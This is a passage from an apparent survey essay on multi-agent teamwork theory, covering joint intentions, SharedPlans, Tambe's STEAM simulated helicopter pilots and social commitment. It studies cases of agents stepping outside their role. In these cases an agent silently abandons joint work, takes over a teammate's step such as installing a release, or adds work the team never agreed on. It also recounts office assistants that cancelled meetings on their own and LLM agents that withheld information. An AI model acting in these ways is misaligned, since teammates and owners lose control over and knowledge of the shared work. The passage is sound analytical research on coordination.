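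Jennings compared three communities of agents. The responsible agents followed the whole model. The selfish agents formed teams and agreed plans in the same way, but an agent that found the joint work pointless stopped without telling the others. The implicit agents never formed teams. Each planned its own work and passed on data it thought others could use. The selfish community is the most useful comparison for the duty to inform, because its agents differ from the responsible ones only in what they do after discovering a problem.

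Jennings measured wasted effort, the cycles an agent spent on the joint work after an event had made that work pointless. He varied the chance of such an event from 0% to 100% and averaged 100 runs at each setting. The responsible community wasted the least effort and the selfish one the most. As such events became more likely, waste rose much more steeply in both comparison groups than in the responsible community.

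The results differed by cause. If the fault turned out to be momentary, or the network changed radically, the implicit agents did as well as the responsible ones. In these cases the bad news was network data, which the monitoring agent passed on because other agents could use it. But if the diagnosis agent found that it had too little data to finish, or the monitoring agent lost its feed, the implicit agents did as badly as the selfish ones. These problems concerned the state of an agent's own work, which implicit agents did not share. Jennings had to add a time limit of 80 cycles, because otherwise the monitoring agent would have waited forever for a diagnosis.

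Likewise, a shared feed of the shop's site data would let everyone see that the tax was right, but it would not show that the coding agent had given up.

In another test, Jennings gave the agents extra tasks that could delay an agreed step. Responsible agents told their teammates about the delay, and the teammates did other work in the meantime. Implicit agents sat idle until the missing result arrived, so their diagnosis finished later and took more effort. Jennings had made the agents' tasks more interdependent for this test, and the difference would have been smaller in the original set-up.

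The responsible agents in that test could also postpone an agreed step when they found a more important task, work out a new time and then announce it. The experiments show that an announced departure from the plan harms a team much less than a silent one. They do not show whether a member should be free to depart from the plan, because no community required the others to agree. Jennings also drew the failures from the model's own list of reasons for dropping a commitment, so the tests covered only problems already included in the model. None of them involved an agent that took over a teammate's part or added work of its own.

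### Shared plans and helping

Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, start from the plan and ask what each member must believe and intend for the group to have one. They call their account SharedPlans. It revises the theory of Grosz and Sidner that Levesque and colleagues had criticised with the convoy example, and Grosz and Kraus concede that the older version did not commit members to the joint activity or to one another's success. In the new version, a group has a collaborative plan if:

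- the members mutually believe in a way of doing the action, which may still be incomplete;
- each member intends that the group do the action;
- each member intends that the others succeed in their parts;
- individuals or subgroups have plans for those parts.

Here, intending *to* do something differs from intending *that* something happen. Intending that a partner's action succeed gives a member a reason to help.

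In the main example, Kate and Dan make dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together. Both must know exactly how they will make the dessert, but neither needs the details of the other's dish. They cannot both use the same pan at once, so each must consider possible conflicts when choosing how to cook, and tell the other about any they notice. The 1990 rule against obstruction applied only when a member foresaw that their actions would make a partner's part impossible, but for Kate and Dan a possible problem is enough.

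In *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, Grosz and Hunsberger say that when a team gives a task to one agent, the other members must intend that this agent be *able* to do it. The testing agent serves this intention by resending a file that the release agent cannot open, but not by installing the new version itself. In *The Cooperative Problem-Solving Process*, Wooldridge and Jennings likewise describe mutual support as doing one's own part and typically doing what one can to see that the others do theirs.

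### Who may change the plan

Plans usually start out incomplete, and members who fill in the gaps separately may fill them in differently. Suppose two people intend to have dinner together, and one settles on Martha's house while the other settles on Larry's. Both still want the dinner and neither has deceived the other, but they no longer have the same plan.

Grosz and Hunsberger exclude this with the **coordinated cultivation requirement**, which says that members may update their intentions about the group's activity only in accordance with group decisions. Members must also make the updates that a group decision calls for. The rule applies to subgroups as well as individuals, so the coding agent and the testing agent cannot rearrange the release between themselves. Grosz and Hunsberger say the rule captures the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's view that no participant can unilaterally remove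 the constraints of a shared intention.

A group decision in this sense is a social fact, such as a handshake that closes a deal, and it obliges each member to adjust its own intentions. In the shop, the decisions would work as follows:

| The team decides | Each member must then intend | Further obligations |
|---|---|---|
| To correct the tax together | That the team correct the tax | Change this only by group decision |
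| To finish by Friday | That the team correct the tax by Friday | None |
| To write, test and install a new version | That some member or subgroup do each step | None |
| That the release agent installs it | That the release agent install it | The release agent intends to install it; the others intend that it be able to |
| That the coding and testing agents prepare the test data | That those two prepare it | The two form a smaller team, with group decisions of its own |

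People can settle such matters with a nod, but software agents need an explicit mechanism. Grosz and Hunsberger require its definition to specify four things:

1. What inputs members can make, such as "propose", "agree" and "object".
2. When they may make them. For example, only the owner may propose a later deadline.
3. Which combinations of inputs establish a decision, such as agreement from all four members.
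4. How every member gets to know of the decision.

The members may learn of a decision at different times, as long as all of them can eventually verify it. This condition is easier for real systems to meet than mutual belief, but until everyone has learned of the decision, some members will still be following the old plan.

Read literally, the requirement is open to Kautz's objection, since a member that privately found the correction impossible would have to keep intending it until the group decided otherwise. The weak goal again avoids this problem, because the member can stop intending the correction but must tell the others, and the group can then decide what to do next. A team therefore needs both the duty to inform and the rule about group decisions.

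### The line between a member's task and the shared plan

If every choice needed a group decision, no work would get done. Grosz and Hunsberger therefore exempt an agent's intention to do a task that the group has assigned to it alone. The group-decision requirement exists to coordinate matching intentions, and here the agent is the only relevant decision maker. Dan, for example, can choose his own lasagna recipe, and Grosz and Kraus even allow him to contract out part of the lasagna. Members of a subgroup assigned a task must decide together how to do it, but they need not consult the rest of the team.

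How much an agent may decide alone therefore depends on how much the group has already decided. If the team decided that the testing agent would "run the full set of tests", running a shorter set goes against the shared plan. If it decided only that the testing agent would "check the correction", that agent may choose the tests. A principal can word tasks broadly to allow initiative or narrowly to keep control, but has to choose the wording before knowing what will go wrong.

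The requirement clearly applies to taking over a teammate's part. Once the team has decided that the release agent will install the new version, the testing agent cannot install it without a new decision. It is less clear whether the requirement applies to extra work, because it governs intentions about the *group's* activity, and the coding agent might regard the address form as its own project. But the new form would go live with the tax correction, so the testing agent would have to test, and the release agent would have to install, something the team never agreed on.

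Side effects of this kind limit an agent's discretion even within its own task. The testing agent may choose the sequence of its tests. But if those tests place orders on the live site while the release agent is copying the order records, the timing affects both agents, much as the pan affects Kate and Dan. Times and shared resources are among the details that Grosz and Hunsberger leave to group decisions. The conflict is hard to notice, because a testing agent that doesn't know about the copying has no reason to ask about timing.

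A task may also have no owner. Suppose the plan includes refunding customers who paid too much tax, but nobody has said who will do it. Each member then intends that *some* member or subgroup make the refunds. The coding agent cannot just start, because the group must decide who makes them, and two agents that each started without telling the other might refund everyone twice. If nobody had thought of refunds, the team would first have to add them to the plan. A team can make such decisions quickly, for example by letting a member post a claim that stands unless someone objects within ten minutes. But this treats silence as consent, so a release agent that reads no messages for four hours would be counted as agreeing to claims it had not seen.

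The team may prefer to delegate some decisions. In Grosz and Hunsberger's account, a group can decide to give an agent or subgroup authority over them. If the team authorizes the owner to reassign steps, the owner alone can move the installation to the testing agent, and that agent does not act unilaterally by accepting it. This authority does not extend to changing what the tests cover. Everyone must also learn of the new assignment. If the owner tells only the testing agent, the release agent may install the same version an hour later.

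The requirement causes the most difficulty in emergencies. Suppose the testing agent sees that the new version is deleting customers' orders while the release agent, still installing it, does not respond. Grosz and Hunsberger give no rule for this. Their agent design includes an override that lets an urgent option through even if it conflicts with existing commitments. If the option is for the group, however, the agent then proposes it to the group, and the new version keeps deleting orders while the members reply. A GRATE* agent, by contrast, could put its own agreed step aside for something more urgent and tell the others afterwards. But if every agent could also interfere with a teammate's step on the same terms, any agent that overrated its own concerns could interrupt the release.

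A better solution uses the third part of a decision mechanism, the combination of inputs that establishes a decision, which can be a single member's input. The team can agree beforehand that any member's "stop" halts an installation until the others have looked at it. The testing agent can then act at once and still be acting on a group decision. This power should cover only stopping, since permission to halt a bad installation doesn't give an agent authority to install its own repair. The team must also decide what state to return the site to, because a half-installed version may do more damage than either the old or the new one.

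### Delay and deadlock

The GRATE* experiments give some idea of how much time group decisions take. The same event triggered the diagnosis in each community. The first implicit agent began at cycle 7 whether messages took one cycle or fifteen to arrive, but the responsible agents began at cycle 19 with the one-cycle delay and at cycle 131 with the fifteen-cycle delay. The extra computing mattered much less. The two communities differed little unless Jennings restricted each agent to fewer than five reasoning steps per cycle.

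Jennings blames most of the delay on the way GRATE* agents reached agreement. They built each team from scratch, and a leader settled the timing of every step in turn. The implicit agents started quickly because their designer had already made most of these decisions. A designer could do much the same for a responsible team, though Jennings doubts its delays would ever be as short as the implicit agents'.

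Slow agreement is sometimes an advantage. In the stalled release, the testing agent plans to take over at two o'clock. If all four members must agree, the takeover has to wait until three, when the release agent finishes copying and can explain the delay. The team loses an hour but avoids a mistaken takeover. But if the release agent has crashed for good, the same rule blocks the takeover forever, because it requires a vote that the release agent can't cast.

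Requiring only three of the four members to agree removes this deadlock, but it would also let the others replace a healthy release agent at ten past two. A time limit is better if the team bases it on roughly how long the work takes. Counting a member as absent after five hours of silence would cover the four hours of copying and still leave more than a day before the deadline. When the release agent returns, it must check for new decisions before it installs anything, or it may carry out a step that is no longer assigned to it.

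Members can also disagree when all of them are present. If two of the four want the new address form and two do not, there is no majority, so the existing plan stands under the coordinated cultivation requirement. This does little harm when the dispute is over a form, but a great deal when the existing plan is to continue an installation that is deleting orders. The team needs a different default for that case and has to choose it before the installation starts, because the member whose vote would break the tie may be the one not answering.

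## Taking over a failed role and the cost of telling the team

Among the simulated helicopter pilots that Tambe built in the mid-1990s, it was common for a team member to stop answering. The pilots were programs in a military training simulator, where they flew alongside hundreds of other software agents and some humans. In their main task, called Attack, a company of up to eight helicopters flies to a holding point and waits while one or two scouts go ahead to inspect the battle position. When the scouts report back, the others move up and fire at enemy targets from hiding. Then the company flies home together.

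In the first version, the programmers wrote a separate coordination plan for each situation they foresaw, such as a rule that a scout tells the waiting pilots when it has finished. This was good enough for two or three pilots. As the companies grew and the missions became more complicated, exercises in 1995 and 1996 produced failures that nobody had foreseen:

- After an engagement ended abnormally, the commander flew home alone and left the company at the battle position.
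- One pilot processed its orders before the others and set off while they were still at base.
- The only scout crashed into a hillside, and the company waited indefinitely for its report.
- Only a scout reached the holding point. It inspected the battle position anyway, then waited for a company that no longer existed.
- The orders gave nobody the job of scouting, so the whole company waited at the holding point.
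- Every pilot ran out of ammunition, but the company did not conclude that its mission was over.

The commander's flight home repeats the failure in the convoy example, and a duty to inform would have prevented it. The duty does not help the pilots who are waiting for a crashed scout, because none of them believes that the goal is finished. They have no way to infer from the crash that the team cannot go on as it is.

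### Team operators

At first Tambe's group kept adding coordination plans, but they could write a plan for a failure only after it had happened. STEAM replaced these plans with 283 general rules about teamwork.

A pilot in the simulator acts by selecting operators, which are small plans with conditions for starting and stopping. In the first version, every operator, even "engage the enemy", belonged to a single pilot. STEAM separates team operators such as this from individual operators, such as hiding one's own helicopter. To start a team operator, a team leader begins an exchange of requests and confirmations through which the members form a joint intention.

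Each pilot keeps a private record of its own beliefs and its own copy of a "team state", which records what it thinks the team mutually believes. A pilot can end a team operator only by updating the team state. If a fact that would end the operator is in the pilot's private record but not in the team state, the pilot acquires the goal of broadcasting it. These rules implement Theorems 3 and 4 in a program, so the commander can no longer end the engagement privately and go home.

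Suppose a pilot on the way home sees enemy tanks ahead. The company can no longer fly its planned route, so the pilot sends a message that ends the joint intention to fly it, gives evasion as the reason, and adds the tanks' coordinates and direction. The pilot includes the coordinates because the designers declared that evading depends on them. Tambe writes that the pilot "does not evade tanks on its own". Flying the route was the company's action, so the company has to abandon it as a team.

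### Replacing a member that has failed

To deal with the dead scout, STEAM needs to connect each member's role to the team's step. Designers do this with three relations:

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The step succeeds only if every role succeeds | Waiting for a scouting report takes both the scouts and the pilots who wait |
| OR | One successful role is enough | The company can keep fighting while any pilot has ammunition |
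| Dependency | One role cannot succeed unless another does | In formation flight, every pilot depends on the lead helicopter |

Designers can also combine the relations. If a step needs role C and either A or B, the team can continue after losing A or B, but not both, and losing C stops the step. A pilot that sees the only scout crash can therefore infer that the scouting step is impossible, while losing one of six attackers may change nothing.

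When a team operator becomes impossible for a reason of this kind, STEAM starts another one, called "repair". Each member first checks whether a single failed role caused the trouble. If so, the team looks for a substitute in four steps:

1. Each member compares the requirements of the failed role with its own capabilities and those of the others. Whoever caused the failure is out of the running.
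2. It rules out any candidate whose present role is already critical, for instance because everyone else depends on it.
3. A remaining candidate volunteers and announces the change of role to the team. The leader of a subteam can volunteer the whole subteam.
4. The new holder of the role drops its old duties.

This solves the case where nobody was ordered to scout. The pilots infer that an unassigned role has failed, a subteam with the right capabilities volunteers, and the mission continues.

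Repair is itself a team operator, so the duty to inform applies to it too. A member that finds a solution, or finds that there is none, must tell the others. If no substitute exists, the team moves to an operator called "complete failure", which in Attack means flying back to base. Tambe made this a team operator as well, so that no member would take such a drastic step without consulting the rest.

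Unlike joint-intention theory alone, STEAM allows a takeover only if the role has failed, the team's step depends on it, the volunteer is free, and the team hears about the change. These conditions restrict the volunteer, but it announces the takeover without asking for approval. Tambe describes no vote on candidates, and when members disagree about what to do next, subordinates follow the leader's choice.

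The first step also checks only a candidate's capabilities, not its permissions. In a helicopter company, any pilot able to scout was presumably allowed to. But in the online shop, STEAM's matching would count the testing agent's password for the live site as a qualification for installing the new version. A designer who wants roles to limit authority must add a check on permissions.

Another weakness of the procedure is that an agent can take over a role that has not failed. In the stalled release, the testing agent might conclude at two o'clock that the release agent has failed and volunteer at once, since its own work is done. It announces the takeover, but the release agent is still busy copying and does not read the message. The release agent may still object in time, but the announcement does not stop the testing agent from making the mistake.

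The pilots could more easily judge whether a teammate had failed, because a destroyed helicopter is visible. When Tambe moved STEAM to simulated football, players often did not notice a teammate's failure, such as a failed pass, and only 38% of the rules carried over. An agent that goes quiet while copying files is more like the football case, because its teammates can't easily see whether it has failed.

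STEAM also accepts any suitable volunteer rather than looking for the best one. *Hybrid BDI-POMDP Framework for Multiagent Teaming* (2011) describes a later method that keeps the team plans but searches for the role allocation with the best expected result, taking possible failures into account. In a simulated disaster rescue, this method assigned roles about as well as human experts.

### When a message is worth sending

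The Attack pilots had 17 team operators, each of which could require messages to start and end. Radio messages take time and can reveal a pilot's position to the enemy. STEAM therefore compares the harm a message would do to the team with the expected harm of staying silent.

Suppose a pilot learns that a joint step is over. Let B be the benefit to the team of ending the step properly, Cc the cost of the message, τ (tau) the probability that the others do not know the step is over, and Cmt the penalty if members end it at different times. Sending a message incurs Cc but guarantees coordination, while staying silent avoids Cc but incurs Cmt with probability τ.

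```
EU(speak)       =  B − Cc
EU(stay silent) =  (1 − τ)·B + τ·(B − Cmt)  =  B − τ·Cmt

Speak if   τ·Cmt > Cc
```

EU stands for expected utility, the average benefit weighted by probability. In clear weather, the pilots say nothing when they pass a waypoint, because the others have probably seen it and little harm follows if one has not. They do report tanks, even though the others have probably seen them, because the penalty is high if one has not. A pilot that is the only survivor has nobody left to inform, so τ is zero and it stays silent. STEAM applies the same test before starting a step, using the probability that teammates are not committed to it and the penalty for starting without them.

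A pilot may also be unsure whether the step is really over, since a distant tank may pose no threat. Let δ (delta) be the probability that the event does end the step, and Cn the nuisance cost of telling the team to stop when it should not have. Silence then costs δ·τ·Cmt on average, while a message costs Cc plus the risk of a false alarm:

```
Speak if   δ·τ·Cmt  >  Cc + (1 − δ)·Cn
```

For doubtful cases, STEAM has a second kind of message, which reports only a *threat* to the joint intention. This message has no nuisance cost but benefits the team somewhat less than a clear announcement. A pilot that fails in its own role sends this kind of message, because the team may manage without that pilot.

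The stalled release illustrates the arithmetic, with invented numbers. At two o'clock, the testing agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the release agent has crashed for good (δ = 0.1) and a 90% chance that the others have not noticed (τ = 0.9). The team would lose 600 minutes by discovering a crash late, 5 by handling a message, and 240 by acting on a false announcement, because it would throw away the copying. For the message "the release agent has failed", the left side is 0.1 × 0.9 × 600 = 54 and the right side is 5 + 0.9 × 240 = 221, so the testing agent should not send it. A warning that the release agent *may* have failed avoids the 240-minute loss. If the warning is worth 15 minutes less than a firm announcement, the right side is 5 + 15 = 20, which is less than 54, so the agent should send it. If the agent later becomes certain of the crash, the left side is 540 and the right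 side is 5, so it should make the announcement.

Real STEAM agents use "low", "medium" and "high" rather than figures this precise, and their designers supply the costs and penalties. To estimate τ, a pilot assumes that nearby teammates have the same sensors and so see what it sees.

That assumption fails when a sensor misses something or a message doesn't arrive. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* describes a run in which two attackers were supposed to land at a waypoint while a scout flew on. One attacker's sensor missed the waypoint, and it followed the scout towards the enemy. In another run, the scout called the attackers forward, but one did not receive the message and stayed behind indefinitely. The researchers collected dozens of such reports, and the agents involved never noticed that anything was wrong. Each took the others' silence as a sign that they were still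 coordinated.

The attacker with the broken sensor did not violate the duty to inform, because it had learned nothing to report. Human observers usually spotted such failures quickly, since one helicopter was landing while its partner flew away. The researchers propose that agents do the same by watching key teammates and comparing their behaviour with what the shared plan predicts. They prove that, under certain conditions, this catches every such disagreement without false alarms. This monitoring complements the duty to inform, which can work only when somebody knows what has happened.

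### Balanced, cautious and reckless teams

Tambe tested the threshold by comparing three kinds of team. Balanced agents followed it, while cautious agents ignored it and always sent the message. Reckless agents communicated only when the penalty for miscoordination was high. All three used STEAM and the same cost settings, so the experiment compares different amounts of communication within one model of teamwork.

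Teams of four pilots flew the Attack mission under six conditions. The balanced team completed it every time. It sent fewer messages when everyone could hear the same radio channels or when the penalty for sending a message rose, and more when poor visibility made the pilots unsure of their positions. The cautious team also completed every mission, but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team failed even under normal conditions. It got stuck on the way to the battle position because nobody sent a message that the others almost certainly needed but whose absence carried only a medium penalty. With shared radio channels it reached the battle position, but other missing messages then left members stranded there.

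Telling teammates too much can also stop a team from working. On Tambe's single workstation, the cautious team could not run in real time with more than six pilots in Attack or more than seven in a second task, Transport. The cautious team sent more messages when there was more joint activity (a correlation of 0.80). The balanced team sent fewer messages, and its correlation was −0.34 because its members said little while cooperation was going smoothly.

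The Transport task, in which helicopters carrying troops take off from ships, meet their armed escorts at a link-up point and fly with them to a landing zone, was an exception. The reckless team completed the test mission with one or two messages, far fewer than the balanced team sent. Tambe accepted that the threshold had some room for improvement. But when Tambe changed the scenario so that the transports reached the link-up point late, the balanced team still performed properly and the reckless team did not. The agents could not know in advance which scenario they were in, so they could not tell whether the extra messages would be needed.

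The pilot teams also took part in about ten larger military exercises, where expert human pilots judged them favourably. In benchmark runs of Attack, STEAM avoided almost all of the earlier kinds of failure. In the two hopeless cases, where the only scout or the rest of the company was gone, whoever was left now flew home.

Later critics doubted that the approach would work for much larger groups. Dutta, Jennings and Moreau (2011), in *Cooperative Information Sharing to Improve Distributed Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that reaching a joint belief among many scattered agents takes so many messages that it becomes a bottleneck, especially when the whole team must recommit after every change of plan. Their own agents act on estimates of one another's states and share information only after a task, and only with the agents that took part in it. In a simulated telephone network, this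 method connected up to 60% more calls than established routing methods and needed as little as a quarter of the messages. The comparison did not include STEAM, and failure matters less in routing calls, where no one is left stranded at a battle position. The results support using joint commitments sparingly in large systems, but do not show that small teams can do without them.

### When reaching mutual belief does not pay

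The experiments show that the threshold beats two crude alternatives, but not how close it comes to the best possible rule. To find out, Pynadath and Tambe built a mathematical model called the Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem (COM-MTDP). It specifies the possible states of the world, the actions and messages available to each agent, what each agent can observe, and a reward shared by all agents. A policy determines what each agent does and says, given everything it has seen and heard so far. Its value is the total reward the team can expect from following it.

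In this model, mutual belief has value only if it leads to actions that earn more reward. A joint persistent goal commits its members to mutual belief regardless of how much reward they lose by establishing it, so the model can show how much the team gains or loses by keeping that commitment.

If messages are free, no policy does better than telling everyone everything. If every agent can observe the whole state of the world, messages are useless, so agents shouldn't send any that have a cost. Otherwise, an agent that learns that the goal is achieved should tell its teammates when the expected loss from their carrying on unaware is at least as great as the cost of the message. STEAM's threshold has the same form but reduces the calculation to three numbers. The exact version adds up the results of every possible past and future, and the work grows exponentially with the number of time steps.

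Pynadath and Tambe call the exact rule locally optimal because it finds the best choice for one agent at the moment it first learns that the goal is achieved. Jennings's agents, which always announce success, are locally optimal only if telling the team is worth the cost in every situation where an agent could learn this.

To measure the losses, Pynadath and Tambe simulated an armed escort and a weakly armed transport on their way across enemy territory. An enemy radar stands somewhere along the route. The escort can destroy it, but the transport has to fly low, at half speed, until it knows that the radar is gone. It may see the destruction for itself, or the escort may send a message. The team earns more the sooner both helicopters arrive. Pynadath and Tambe varied the cost of a message and the visibility of the radar's destruction from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 121 combinations.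 The table shows how much reward each policy lost compared with the locally optimal one:

| Policy | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always tell (Jennings) | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never tell | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low penalty for miscoordination | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium penalty | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always telling the transport did worst when messages carried a high penalty and the transport would probably see the destruction anyway. Never telling it did worst in the opposite case. The two policies' averages are almost equal, but this depends on giving the same weight to all 121 combinations of message penalty and chance of seeing the destruction, and they would not have equal weight in any real application.

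STEAM did better on average than both, but for any given combination of cost and visibility, it either always sent the message or never did. The exact rule also considered where the transport was. Even a high-cost message is worth sending when the transport would otherwise travel slowly for a long way, and a lower-cost one may not be worth sending when it has almost arrived. So in many of the combinations, the best policy sometimes left the transport uninformed, because reaching mutual belief would have made the team worse off.

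The results also explain the exception in the Transport task, where the balanced team sent extra messages. Pynadath and Tambe recreated the task's conditions and found that STEAM had a "general propensity towards extraneous communication" when teammates were unlikely to see an event and communication costs were high.

When the destruction was easy to see, the best policy found by a full search was for the escort to wait one time step and watch how far the transport moves. The escort then sends the message only if the transport is still moving slowly, since a transport that has sped up already knows. This policy gained only 0.011 on average over the locally optimal rule, and took more than 150 minutes to find, compared with under 5 seconds for that rule. But the method is simple enough for a designer to copy. Before interrupting a teammate, an agent would check whether the teammate is already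 behaving as if it knew.

The analysis assumes that messages arrive instantly and intact, that every agent wants exactly what the team wants, and that everyone knows the model. The example is also mild, because the worst result of the escort's silence is a late arrival, whereas the company whose commander flew home remained at the battle position without knowing why. The analysis covers only announcements that a goal has been achieved, and Pynadath and Tambe leave bad news to future extensions of the method.

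### A duty that depends on the agent's own estimate

Tambe denies that the threshold has to depart from joint-intention theory. Since the theory does not require messages, an agent may choose the most efficient way of reaching mutual belief. This is a good defence when τ is low. For example, a pilot that passes a waypoint in clear weather can reasonably think the whole company has seen it.

The defence does not cover an agent that stays silent because messages are burdensome to send or the penalty is small. Such an agent may be almost sure that its teammates do not know. Under Theorems 3 and 4, it would still be committed to informing them and would have to look for an easier way or a better moment. In STEAM's published procedure, however, the agent records the fact as mutually believed in its copy of the team state whether or not it sends a message, so nothing makes it tell them later.

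The rule for starting the next step then compounds the error. If the same team has just finished a joint step and only one next step is available, a pilot assumes that its teammates are committed to that step, because only mutual belief could have ended the last one. After a silent ending, the pilot has no basis for this assumption. If the cost of messages is high enough, a pilot could end one joint step and begin another without telling anyone, while still recording that the whole team agrees. For tanks, the high penalty that the designers set prevents this, so the rule that a pilot does not evade alone depends on that setting.

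Part of the duty survives in STEAM. Because STEAM counts costs to the whole team, an agent may not keep quiet merely to save itself trouble. And if all the members know the threshold and the values in it, they can still infer from a teammate's silence that nothing has happened that would justify a message. That inference fails if each member sets its own values, because a silent teammate may think the others need to know little.

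Language-model agents usually have to make such estimates themselves, and they may not share information even when the penalty for sending it is low. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) puts language models in a setting where sending information carries no penalty for the sender and they are told to maximise the whole group's revenue. By STEAM's rule, an agent should then report anything a teammate might lack and need. Some of the models still withheld information or sent it late.

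Sending a message also does not ensure that the recipient can use it. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, gave a model a complete table of 1,024 entries and asked it about one entry at a time. It answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and got all 25 only when it was allowed more reasoning. In another test, a smaller model had to tell its partner which entry it needed, but left this out in 32 of 50 exchanges. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) finds that pairs of agents with separate information do worse than a single agent could do alone, partly because they do not ask each other for the facts they lack.

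STEAM's calculation assumes that sending a message makes the fact known. If a message works only with probability s, the rule becomes "speak if s·τ·Cmt > Cc". Messages are then less worthwhile when a teammate is inattentive, and if the teammate is inattentive enough, the agent should stay silent. Under joint-intention theory, the agent should instead try again.

Better information would improve the estimates. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) values a message by how much it improves the recipient's next step, minus the burden it creates. *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (2026) has agents send a message only if its value to the team outweighs the resources needed to deliver it, much as STEAM does. But each sender also learns from a regular broadcast what its teammates already know, so it has less need to guess τ from its own observations.

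*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes an office system built on STEAM in which agents judged for themselves whether to consult anyone. These assistants rescheduled meetings and volunteered their users for presentations in a research group. In the first version, each assistant learned from its user's answers when to ask and when to act alone. If it asked and the user did not reply, it waited indefinitely while the other participants sat in the meeting room with no news. The designers then let the assistants act alone after five minutes without an answer. One cancelled the group's weekly research meeting by mistake. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, because its rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else. Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director and later volunteered him for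 a presentation he did not want to give.

The next version weighed the quality of each possible decision against the harm of keeping people waiting. It could also combine moves, for example by asking the user, postponing the meeting once to gain time, and deciding alone only if there was still no answer. Scerri and colleagues report that these assistants made thousands of sensible decisions over several months. Even so, some users wanted guarantees, so the designers let them forbid or require particular actions regardless of the assistant's calculation. A team could treat the duty to inform in the same way, leaving waypoints to each member's judgement but requiring a report before any member takes over another's role.

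## Notice, permission and the sense in which this is an obligation

If the testing agent in the online shop never reports that its tests have finished, it has let the coding agent down, but joint-intention theory doesn't imply that it has also wronged the coding agent. Under Theorems 3 and 4, a member has the persistent goal of making its discovery mutually believed. Neither theorem gives anyone a claim to the report that would let them demand it or complain if it never came.

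"Duty" therefore overstates what the formulas contain. A member that loses the goal of informing its teammates breaks no rule of the theory. Its teammates can conclude only that they were wrong to think they had a team, as in any case of desertion.

### A goal or a debt

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi argued that an account of this kind leaves out what holds groups together. In a *social commitment*, one agent (the debtor) is committed to another (the creditor) to do something. The debtor is obliged to do it, and the creditor has corresponding rights, including the right to complain if the debtor does not. Two agents can have the same goal, and each know that the other has it, without being socially committed to each other. *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* distinguishes social commitment from individual and collective commitment, and criticises the picture of a group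 as a "shared mind". Castelfranchi still explains joint activity in terms of mental states, and holds that it is really held together by the goals that members have about one another.

*Group Intentions* (Singh 1990) objected more broadly to reducing social structure to beliefs and goals. A team building a house may intend to put the roof on after the walls, even though the crew that builds the walls will move to another job and does not care about the roof. An army keeps its intentions even if it includes drafted pacifists and enemy spies. Singh concluded that informing the others when one drops an intention is "only a special convention", sensible in some groups but not in all, and suspected that the requirement came from the study of conversation, where what people do mainly affects one another's minds.

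Levesque and colleagues could accept most of this, because they never claimed that every group is a team. The members of the wall crew are more like drivers in ordinary traffic than drivers in a convoy. Still, the examples show that agents don't acquire a duty to inform one another just because each is given part of the same job, even if their owner calls them a team.

Singh later gave an example that is harder to answer in *Commitments in multiagent systems*. Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, perhaps only to keep Alessia from accepting a different offer. Alessia may realize this and not believe that Bianca intends to supply the camera. The two have no mutual belief in the sale, yet Bianca is committed, and Alessia can file a complaint. A commitment can also exist without the matching goal. An airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats is committed to every passenger,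 but it cannot have the goal of boarding them all.

The camera example shows a weakness in the duty to inform. In the 1990 theory, the duty lapses if a teammate doubts that the member would honour it, whereas a debt still stands when the creditor doubts it will be paid. Smith and Cohen's version is closer to a debt because a requester's commitment is *towards* a particular agent. But this only determines whom the requester must inform, and nothing in the definition gives that agent a right to complain.

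The best reply to Castelfranchi and Singh is that an obligation does not ensure that an agent will act on it. Singh agrees that an agent may never adopt the goal of doing what it has committed to do, and may risk a penalty instead. Joint-intention theory describes the state of mind that leads an agent to send the report, and a designer has to produce that state somehow. The two approaches are also compatible. Dunin-Keplicz and Verbrugge (2004) formalise social commitments and collective intentions in a single logical framework, and then define several versions of collective commitment.

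Which approach a team needs more depends on who builds its agents. An owner who builds all three of the shop's agents can give each the goal of informing the others. If the agents come from different suppliers, as Singh has in mind, the owner cannot control their goals and can specify only what they owe one another. In Singh's account, members can also owe their commitments to the team as a whole, so a member need not know who the others are. An organisation that hosts the team can then penalise members that break their commitments, as eBay might penalise a seller that does not ship.

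However, a creditor's rights do not by themselves limit what an agent may do on its own initiative. Suppose the release agent owes the owner a site that charges the right tax by Friday. If the testing agent installs the new version instead of the release agent, the owner has no complaint under that commitment. To prevent this, the owner needs a separate commitment from the testing agent to leave the live site alone.

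### Gilbert and Bratman on leaving

Margaret Gilbert treats the right to complain as part of acting together. In *Joint Commitment*, she places what she calls a joint commitment at the core of acting together, agreements and social conventions. People enter a joint commitment by openly expressing to each other that they are ready to do so. They then share a single commitment, rather than a set of personal commitments that happen to match.

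Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2021), in *Why We Need a New Normativism About Collective Action*, describe the obligations that come with a shared intention on Gilbert's view. Each party owes it to the others to act in a way that suits the intention, and the others may rebuke a party that does not. Unless the parties have a special understanding, none of them can change, end or withdraw from the intention without the concurrence of all. A party that leaves without it violates the joint commitment, which remains in force. Gilbert does not regard these obligations as moral, so she can hold that partners in a crime have them too.

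In one of Gilbert's examples, Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. Early on, Ned realises that the climb will be too much for him and decides to go only halfway, but he puts off telling Olive until they reach that point. On the way they meet Pam, who asks how far they intend to go, and Olive replies that they intend to hike to the top. Gilbert considers this answer correct, because Ned cannot rescind *their* intention by changing his mind. Michael and Butterfill, in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, contrast this with Michael Bratman's view that Ned and Olive stopped having a shared intention as soon as Ned changed his mind.

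Joint-intention theory supports neither of them. Ned's private decision ends the joint persistent goal. He must still intend to tell Olive, but he may wait until they are halfway up. Gilbert holds that Ned is still obligated to climb until Olive agrees to stop.

Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, accepts that people who act together usually have obligations to one another. He traces these to ordinary morality: someone has made a promise, or has given an assurance on which the other relies. He then describes shared activities in which neither party seems obliged to carry on:

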